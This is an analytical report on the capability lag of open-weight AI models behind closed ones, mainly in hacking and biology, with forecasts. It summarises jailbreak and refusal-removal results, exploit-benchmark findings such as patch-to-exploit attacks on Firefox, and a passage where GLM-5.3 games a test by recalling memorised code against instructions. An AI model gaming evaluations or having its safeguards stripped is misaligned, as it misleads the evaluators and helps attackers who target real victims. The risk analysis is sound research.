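ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests exploit writing in more depth, using 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark awards credit for 16 milestones, the highest of which is full control over what the program does. Neither GLM-5.2 nor K3 ever reached full control, so a test that only gave credit for full control would have given both zero.

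Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks used to test whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and its score is the number of steps it completes before it gets stuck or runs out of tokens.

Some testers combine many benchmarks into a capability index for hacking alone. Epoch AI first did this in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, using about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. CAISI also fits its hacking scale separately from its general one.

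### AISI's July study

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. At all four difficulty levels of the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both models did worse on the simulated network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking. V4-Pro's lag on that test was therefore at least seven months, so AISI's headline range of four to seven months slightly understates it.

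AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap probably narrowed, but the evidence isn't strong. The two ranges overlap, the newer one comes from only two models, and AISI ran the 2025 tests internally.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than results from the short tasks, because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

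On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro, about 45 times less. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, but it ran the open-weight models through other companies, so it may have paid different amounts.

The closed models that AISI matched with open-weight models all came out by February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat them. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the model significantly better at multi-step attacks, where open-weight models were weakest. Just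 after a jump like this, open-weight models can be only a few months behind and still be far less capable.

### Kimi K3

The British and American institutes tested K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before the planned release of its weights. The table combines figures from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the more exact scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

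| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws that led to full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The institutes did not convert these scores into months, but CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2 gives a minimum lag. In that report, the closed model GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench, which is above K3's score. OpenAI released it 95 days before K3's weights were due, so the lag on this benchmark is at least three months. It could be longer, because an older closed model may have passed K3's level first.

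K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. An average of 17 steps probably understates the danger, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If K3's true success rate is 10%, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success.

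This assessment was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. Repeating the tests on the downloaded weights would make the result more reliable.

### GLM-5.3

Evaluators have studied GLM-5.3 more closely than any other open-weight model, and they disagree about how far behind it is. NIST, CAISI's parent agency in the US government, put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind on its own index.

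The estimates may differ partly because they count back from different dates. Z.ai planned to release the weights around 28 August, and Epoch AI published on 16 October, seven weeks later. If NIST counted back from the release and Epoch AI from its publication date, both estimates place GLM-5.3 near the level of the closed frontier in the spring, around the time of Mythos Preview. If both counted from the release, the estimates do disagree.

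GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed all of them.

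Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has some interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous. Still, its result roughly agrees with NIST's. Selected outsiders got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, a little under five months before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights.

However, a model that matched Mythos Preview was no longer at the frontier. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, and by late July the leading American models averaged 76%.

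The security company Irregular found a wider gap on long attacks. It ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage scenarios modelled on real incidents, and the model completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on real software rather than a simulation. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI gave the model a released version of Firefox and the public code changes made since, and tested whether it could turn the fixes into working attacks on people who hadn't yet received them. It succeeded for all six releases tested, at roughly $1,000 each. A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that each attack took the model 12 to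 48 hours. The same approach failed on Chrome after about $100,000 of attempts, though a stronger model might succeed. After Epoch AI reported a flaw that all six attacks relied on, Mozilla fixed it.

This study identifies a specific weakness, the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, and shows that a model anyone can download is already good enough to exploit it. The study doesn't estimate a lag, but it is probably more useful to a defender than most of the studies that do.

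### The hacking estimates together

The table also includes an estimate from Lyptus Research, which tested models on 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes the results.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Test | Backward lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
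| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | At least 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking index | 4 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | At least 3 months (calculated here from CAISI's scores) |
| NIST | GLM-5.3 | Hacking ability | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Several | 291 tasks | 5.7 months |

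Four months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for short, well-defined tasks, and seven months or more for long attacks. Someone planning defences should probably use the shorter estimate, since many harmful uses of a model don't require it to run a whole attack alone.

### What can distort these figures

The number of tokens a model may use has a large effect on its score. Lyptus Research measures ability as a time horizon, which is how long a task a model can handle, measured by the time a human would take. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, or 1.8 doublings. Lyptus found that the time horizon of frontier models doubles every 5.7 months, so the larger limit was equivalent to about ten months of progress. A tester who gave closed models the larger limit and open-weight models the smaller one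 could therefore find a ten-month lag between equally capable models.

AISI avoided this by giving every model the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It also checked that raising the limit to 50 million did not change which closed models were the closest matches.

Comparing models at equal token limits may still understate what cheap models can do. For the price of one long run on The Last Ones with Opus 4.5, an attacker could buy about 71 with V4-Pro. The extra runs will help with steps that V4-Pro completes only occasionally, though not with steps it can never do. Testers should report results at equal cost as well as at equal tokens.

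Elicitation, testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability, is another weak point. AISI did not specially tune prompts or tools for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI used a standard general-purpose agent program for most of its tests, but a criminal group that has chosen one model can spend months building better tools for it.

There are also too few long and difficult tests. Only eight of AISI's 70 short tasks are at expert level, so each counts for 12.5 percentage points of the expert score. The joint assessment of K3 used only one network.

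Models may also remember the answers. In one test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that recalled code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model kept relying on recall even when told not to. Closed models do it too, so the effect on the lag may be small, but the scores exaggerate how well any of these models would do on code they had never seen.

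### Safeguards and changes after release

When CAISI measured the abilities of closed models, it switched off their outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. This was right because the aim was to find out what the models can do. But the public gets those models with the filters on, so the most useful model for an attacker without special access may be an open-weight one, even if it is months behind.

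GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how CAISI phrased the request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering). But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, which have no stated malicious purpose.

These refusals offer little protection once someone has the weights. Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals and found that the altered model could still do most of its normal work. CAISI did not test altered models, so its results show only how easy misuse is for someone who can only write prompts.

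Further training can also add capabilities to a model, as Z.ai's training did with the GLM-5.2 base model. Few attackers could match that effort today, but other developers with enough money and skill could attempt something similar with any open-weight model. Evaluators should therefore retest important models as better tools and fine-tuned versions appear.

### Developers can change the lag

Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material about hacking from its reinforcement learning tasks and from the text used in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. It kept the general coding material. On Moonshot's internal hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained with the hacking material scored 90.5%.

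The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. On CAISI's scale, where a gain of 400 points means ten times the odds of success, the fall in the success rate from 90.5% to 81.0% is about 140 points. CAISI's results for general ability imply that the frontier rose by about 55 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, the removals would add roughly two to three months to the lag. This is only an illustration, because Moonshot's test isn't part of CAISI's scale and hacking ability may improve at a different rate from general ability.

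Even after the removals, K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor on the test, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Much of the hacking skill seems to come with general coding ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The company says it aims to avoid releasing "open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and a model that matched the best closed one would meet that standard.

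Someone could also try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model. That should be harder than removing refusals, because it takes suitable training data, but no published test seems to have measured how much harder. No outside evaluator appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability either. Until one does, a tracker should treat the drop as Moonshot's own measurement.

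Z.ai's post-training shortened the lag by bringing GLM-5.3 closer to the frontier in hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company then held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. That delay lengthened the lag by the same amount. Because choices like these matter so much, past lags are a weaker guide to the next model's lag in hacking than in general capabilities.

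### Biology

The evidence on biology is limited. Most published tests of open-weight models measure whether a model will answer a dangerous question, and few measure whether the answer would help anyone.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions and graded whether it answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI didn't grade accuracy, so a confident wrong answer would count the same as a correct one. The result shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than American models, but it doesn't measure how far behind them GLM-5.2 is in biological ability.

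Many tests of ability are multiple-choice exams on hazardous knowledge or on research skills such as designing laboratory protocols. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes VCT, a virology test, as much more informative. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, also gives models longer tasks on a computer, including one that uses specialised protein-design software. In April 2026 it tested an AI developer's unreleased model with the biological filters off. The model beat every human expert score on the knowledge tests. It also did well on the longer tasks, but SecureBio found those results less conclusive. Running the same tests on each leading open-weight model would give a proper measure of the lag in biology.

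The closest thing to such a figure comes from SaferAI, another nonprofit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks but refused some of CAISI's questions, so the two sets of requests must differ substantially. A lag of a few months is plausible for biology, since it matches the lag in most other fields, but one evaluation of one model can't establish it.

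Other weapons have received even less attention. Anthropic has tested models on simulated tasks in intelligence and weapons development, and found that open-weight models typically scored between its mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos-class models. It considers many of the open-weight models capable enough to be concerning.

Even a good estimate of the lag in biology would not show whether a model helps someone do real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. This result is the best reason to doubt that high exam scores translate directly into danger, though a trial of that size could miss a modest effect.

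The trial used models from mid-2025, which the best open-weight models had matched by spring 2026. Its result therefore offers some reassurance about open-weight models from early 2026, but not about Kimi K3.1 Pro or later models. A new trial could use a downloaded model with its refusals removed, which is what a malicious novice would have.

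## Forecasting when open-weight models will reach a given capability

When a closed model reaches a new level of general capability, open-weight models will probably take 5 to 14 months to match it. That range is a judgement based on a published forecast, how the forecast has compared with later releases, and a simple formula for how fast a developer with less compute can catch up. Open-weight models that can run on a single gaming graphics card have tended to match closed models after about a year or slightly more.

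### Forward and backward lag

The forward lag is the time open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier. If scores on a capability index rise steadily, the two lags are:

- backward lag = gap in points / points the frontier gains per year
- forward lag = gap in points / points open-weight models gain per year

Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open-weight models and the frontier on its capability index, the ECI, in early 2026. The frontier gains about 14 points a year, so at a steady pace, an 8-point gap would put open-weight models where the frontier was about seven months earlier. Epoch AI measured a lag of four months, partly because it counts statistical ties as caught up. If open-weight models also gain 14 points a year, they would need about seven months to reach the frontier's early-2026 level. At 10 points a year, they would need almost ten months.

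A sudden jump at the frontier also lengthens the forward lag but leaves the backward lag unchanged. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Progress Index with 368 points, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. The backward lag was 93 days, and it would have been the same if Fable 5.2 had scored 400.

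The forward lag can be the shorter of the two if open-weight models improve faster than closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an analysis by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. It used data from METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months, with task length doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, 4.4 months is 0.8 doublings, which open models would cover in 3.1 months. There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and if both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones within about 11 months, which few other measures support.

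### The forecast for Mythos Preview's level

In July 2026, the blogger scaling01 forecast when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected outsiders on 7 April. Scaling01 estimated the model's ECI score at 161 and extended a line fitted to the scores of leading Chinese models. The line reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release, although Kimi K3's backward lag on the same index was only about five months.

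| Trend extended | Date it reaches 161 | 90% interval | Months after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 11.0 |
| Moonshot only | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 8.6 |
| Z.ai only | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 8.8 |

The line for all leading Chinese models is the slowest. Going from K3's preliminary score of 155.5 in July to 161 in March requires a gain of only 8.5 points a year, while scaling01 finds that Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 and Z.ai 16.2. But those two companies improved the fastest in the group, so part of their speed may be luck that won't last.

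The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals in the table. They account for uncertainty in each trend line, but not for single models scoring well above or below it. They also treat Mythos Preview's score as exactly 161, although its 90% interval is 158 to 166. At 8.5 points a year, a score of 158 would bring the date forward to about the end of October 2026, and 166 would push it back to October 2027.

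The forecast also covers all Chinese models, including closed ones. In a mid-2026 table from Epoch AI, Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 152.7. That difference is well within the margin of error, but it could grow if more Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

### Checking the forecast against later releases

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, almost two months before the start of the forecast interval for Chinese models as a whole. K3.1 Pro scored higher on the Progress Index than Fable 5, the public model closest in ability to Mythos Preview. By that measure, open-weight models reached the target in seven months, about four months sooner than forecast. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 on the same index at the start of December.

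However, the forecast was for the ECI, on which K3 lagged the frontier by about 5.6 months on the planned release date of its weights, compared with 3.1 months on the Progress Index. If K3.1 Pro shows the same 2.5-month difference, its ECI lag at release was about 4.6 months, which would put it level with the frontier of mid-June. The leading closed models at that time, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5, both scored about 161, so K3.1 Pro may have only just reached the target or narrowly missed it. This is a guess based on one earlier model, and an official ECI score for K3.1 Pro should replace it.

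Some tests still show a large gap. K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 are about level on the Progress Index, but on 60 difficult coding tasks in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, K3.1 Pro scored 16.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 32.2%. The best closed model scored 50.6%. The forecast looks slightly too slow for general benchmarks, but nobody has shown that it was too slow for harder work.

Extending the lag is a worse method than extending the scores, because any line through a shrinking lag eventually reaches zero, whether or not developers can close the gap. Dborin's *Prediction* extended the lag and forecast a frontier-level open model for 3 December 2026, but on that day the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. The choice of index can also change the forecast. scaling01 found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if trends on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index continued,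 but never if ECI trends continued.

### Why a capability spreads while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues explain how open-weight developers can keep catching up with old models without catching up with the leaders. In their model, a developer spends i dollars on training. Chips turn the money into a number of operations, b = f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into performance, p = f_a(b). Together:

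p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. An improvement in either one lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given budget can achieve (the performance effect).

Suppose three developers can use 10^26, 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP, and the compute needed for any given capability falls tenfold a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today is within reach of the first developer immediately, the second after one year and the third after three. But by then, the first developer's 10^26 FLOP achieves what would take 10^29 today, and the developers are still separated by factors of 10 and 100.

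Pilz and colleagues then relax the assumptions that everyone's spending stays fixed and that everyone has the same methods. Leaders have increased their spending faster than others and have become more secretive, and both changes lengthen the lag. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms but almost none of this for GPT-4.

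Performance ceilings reduce the advantage a leader gets from extra compute. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute gives a leader almost no advantage on that task. Some harmful tasks also require only a certain level of skill. Once an open-weight model reaches that level, attackers can use it for the task no matter how far ahead the frontier is, though more capable frontier models may help defenders.

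### A formula for the catch-up time

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the forward lag.

1. A leader reaches a capability with compute C. The follower can afford R times less, or C/R.
2. Better methods and data cut the compute needed by a factor of g each year. After t years, the capability takes C/g^t.
3. The follower's compute grows by a factor of h each year, so after t years it has (C/R) × h^t.
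4. The follower catches up when the two are equal, which happens when (g × h)^t = R.

Taking logarithms gives:

t = ln(R) / ln(g × h)

With R = 10, g = 3 and h = 4.1, the follower needs ln(10) / ln(12.3) = 2.30 / 2.51 ≈ 0.92 years, or about 11 months.

| Yearly growth in the follower's compute (h) | g = 1.57 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1x | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 2x | 24 months | 15 months | 9 months |
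| 1.4x | 2.9 years | 19 months | 10 months |
| 1x | 5.1 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |

These times are illustrations for a tenfold shortfall, not forecasts. The three values of g are the gain Patel and Han measured in small models, the usual figure for pretraining, and Anson Ho's best guess for overall progress.

The top row describes a follower whose compute grows about as fast as a leader's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. The second row is closer to DeepSeek's recent record. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and 9.7 × 10^24 for V4 Pro, which came out 15 months later, so DeepSeek's training compute grew about 2x a year. The third row describes a developer that has a fixed budget but buys better chips. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling in performance per dollar every two years. The last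 row applies only to a developer with a fixed set of chips.

The leader's growth doesn't appear in the formula because the target is a capability the leader has already reached. The backward lag uses k, the yearly growth in the leader's compute, in place of h. With R = 10, g = 3, k = 4 and h = 2, the backward lag is 11 months and the forward lag is 15. The shortfall doubles each year in this example, so the forward lag a year later would be 20 months.

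### Comparing the formula with observed lags

DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a real case to compare with the formula. It scored 149.7 on the ECI in April 2026, almost the same as the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released 8.5 months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16 times what DeepSeek had used for R1. DeepSeek used 2.4 times as much compute for V4 Pro as for R1. The remaining factor of 6.8 must have come from needing less compute for the same score, through better methods, better data or perhaps other companies' model outputs. That works out to a g of about 15 a year. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and if it is wrong by a factor of three, g could be anywhere from 3 to 69.

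Most observed lags are shorter than the formula gives for moderate values of g. Estimates of the lag in general capability in the first half of 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months, though *How far behind are open models?* found eight to ten months on private benchmarks. For a tenfold shortfall and h = 4.1, the formula gives a six-month lag if g is 24 and a four-month lag if g is about 240, which is far above the 2x to 50x range that Ho considers likely.

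A smaller effective shortfall is the more likely explanation for the shortest lags. If distillation reduced a tenfold shortfall to threefold, the lag would be only five months with g = 3 and h = 4.1. We can't tell from the lag alone whether progress was fast or the shortfall was small. The difference matters for forecasting because better protection against distillation could restore the tenfold shortfall.

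The formula also treats compute as the only obstacle. It leaves out the time a training run takes, which Ho puts at perhaps three months, and the weeks between a model's announcement and the release of its weights. It counts only the compute for one training run, although developers spend much of their compute on experiments. It assumes that followers get each improvement as soon as leaders do and benefit from it equally. These simplifications mostly make the calculated time too short, but the formula also leaves out distillation and the advantage of knowing that something is possible, both of which shorten the actual time.

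The safest approach is to take the starting estimate from observed lags and use the formula to see how much a change in R, g or h would shift the forecast.

### When a model fits on consumer hardware

Many people who download a large model can't run it. According to Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, nearly 50 times the 32 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card. Mozilla's configuration for serving K3 uses 64 or more specialised chips. Most users therefore depend on a hosting company, which gives hosts and governments control that they lose once an equally capable model fits on a home computer.

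In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single RTX 5090, a GPU that cost under $2,500, matched the performance of frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use could be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI's running list of findings includes no newer estimate, but its ECI scores allow a rough one. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, scored 144.1. Epoch AI lists it as the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and so fits on an RTX 5090. Epoch AI's frontier series passed 144.1 between the release of o1 in December 2024 and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, so the lag was 11 to 14 months. This assumes that the downloadable version works as well as the hosted one and loses little from the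 lower precision. The score itself could also be off by several points.

Mozilla's figures from September 2026 suggest a substantial gap remains. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points below. That chip need not be a consumer one, and Tom's Hardware gives the example of a small model that needs a data-centre chip with at least 180 gigabytes of memory. The gap for a gaming card must be at least as large, but nobody seems to have converted it into months.

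A policymaker should therefore forecast both when a dangerous capability will appear in downloadable weights and when those weights will run on hardware that an ordinary person can buy. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters complicate safety rules designed around high-compute systems. A rule that covers only models trained with a great deal of compute could miss dangerous models that run on consumer hardware.

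Costs also fall between the two dates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If the same rate applied to GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, which cost about $1,000 each, an equivalent attack would cost $100 to $200 a year later.

### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

**Access to chips** has the most direct effect, because it changes h. A US rule in effect since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases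 to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely.

If Moonshot alone set the open-weight records, releasing a model every twelve months instead of every six would add three months to the average lag, even if each model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Each model would probably also be further behind at release. But other developers' models would offset some of this increase. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December, compared with 93 for Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, and Amazon doesn't depend on Chinese access to chips. Without K3.1 Pro, the lag on that date would therefore have been at most 84 days longer.

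In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho writes that the gap between American and Chinese companies is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. He is less sure about what happens after that, because China may catch up in making its own chips.

**AI-accelerated research** could help the leading developers more, since they have the strongest models and the most chips to run them on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

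This could make the backward lag misleading. If the frontier's pace doubled to 28 ECI points a year while open-weight models stayed at 14, an 8-point gap would be a backward lag of 3.4 months but a forward lag of seven months. The backward lag would have halved just as open-weight models started to fall further behind, so a tracker should always report the gap in points as well.

Open-weight developers also get some of this help. scaling01 found that K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes experiments run efficiently on chips, which saves time and money.

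**Scale-dependent advances** favour whoever has the most compute. Making up a tenfold compute shortfall takes 3.3 doublings of efficiency, which is 23 months at the 7-month doubling time Forethought gives for historical compute growth and 43 months at its 13-month figure for fixed compute. A follower with a fixed set of chips could need almost twice as long as the historical rate implies. A follower whose compute is growing would get the same gains as the leader, but later. Forethought also argues that these advances become easier to spot at larger scale, so a leader can't expect to keep one secret for long once followers can train at a similar scale.

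**Closed developers that withhold models** make the lag harder to define. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, so scaling01's forecast of an 11-month lag becomes more than 12 months if measured from that date. Withholding a model can also lengthen the lag by stopping rivals from training on its answers.

Lack of funding may hold back open-weight developers before lack of technical ability does. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will have trouble raising funds as soon as late 2026, and that the effect on their models will appear three to nine months later. The piece also calls it surprising that closed models hadn't already pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. It predicts that closed models will pull further ahead on work where they can be trained on feedback from real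 users, such as coding with agents.

**A developer's decision to stop publishing weights** could suddenly lengthen the lag. The analyst firm RedMonk found that delays between announcing models and releasing their weights have grown, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. The reasons for the delays have shifted from safety checks to business. Meta released Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, took 96 days to release Llama 3.1's, and never released those of its largest Llama 4 model. Some companies have become more open. Baidu, for example, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason.

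A forecaster should estimate the risk that a developer withholds its weights separately from technical progress. If Moonshot has an 80% chance of matching a capability within a year, and a 75% chance of publishing the weights if it does, the chance of an open-weight model from Moonshot is 60%. If a second developer had the same odds and the two were independent, the chance that at least one would release such a model would be 84%. They are not fully independent, because a chip rule or a new Chinese export policy would affect both, so the true figure is between 60% and 84%.

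## Updating risk estimates and deciding when to act

A government should decide in advance what evidence will make it act, and should start preparing when a closed model first shows a dangerous capability, because nobody can withdraw the capability once it is in an open-weight model. In hacking, open-weight models have recently matched closed models after about four to seven months. A US agency recommended a monitoring system along these lines in 2024. The US government has since built parts of it, but its newest testing programme reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

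### From capability to risk

How much harm a model adds depends on five things, which can change independently:

- Capability: what the model can do in the hands of someone who knows how to use it.
- Access: who can get the model and afford to run it. According to *GLM-5.3*, that model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming graphics card has.
- Safeguards: how much they slow down a determined user. For downloaded weights, the safe assumption is hardly at all.
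- Attackers' other options: what the same people could do with search engines, existing hacking tools or closed models.
- Defences: how quickly likely victims can fix the weaknesses that the model exploits.

Marginal risk is the harm that open weights add beyond what attackers could do anyway. NTIA built its 2024 report around this idea and set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must also exceed the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines. Finally, when the decision is whether to restrict weights, it must exceed the risk from weights already public.

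As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 criminal groups try to break into hospitals each year. With existing tools 2% succeed, and with a new open-weight model 5% would. The model then adds 30 break-ins, though a journalist might attribute all 50 to it. If it also attracts 500 groups that would not otherwise have tried, it adds another 25. If hospitals fix the flaws the model exploits best, so that success rates fall to 1% with existing tools and 2% with the model, it adds only 10 break-ins among the original 1,000 groups.

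How much an open-weight model helps an attacker depends heavily on which closed model they would otherwise use. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many requests that the nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none. But another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-5.2 helps an attacker much less if they have a working jailbreak for either of those models, at least until the developer patches it.

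NTIA's third condition makes sense for a single decision but can mislead over a series of them. If each new model raises attackers' success rate by one percentage point, a government that ignores increases below two points won't act even after ten releases have raised the rate by ten points. It should therefore also compare each model with those available at a fixed date, such as the start of 2026. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another.

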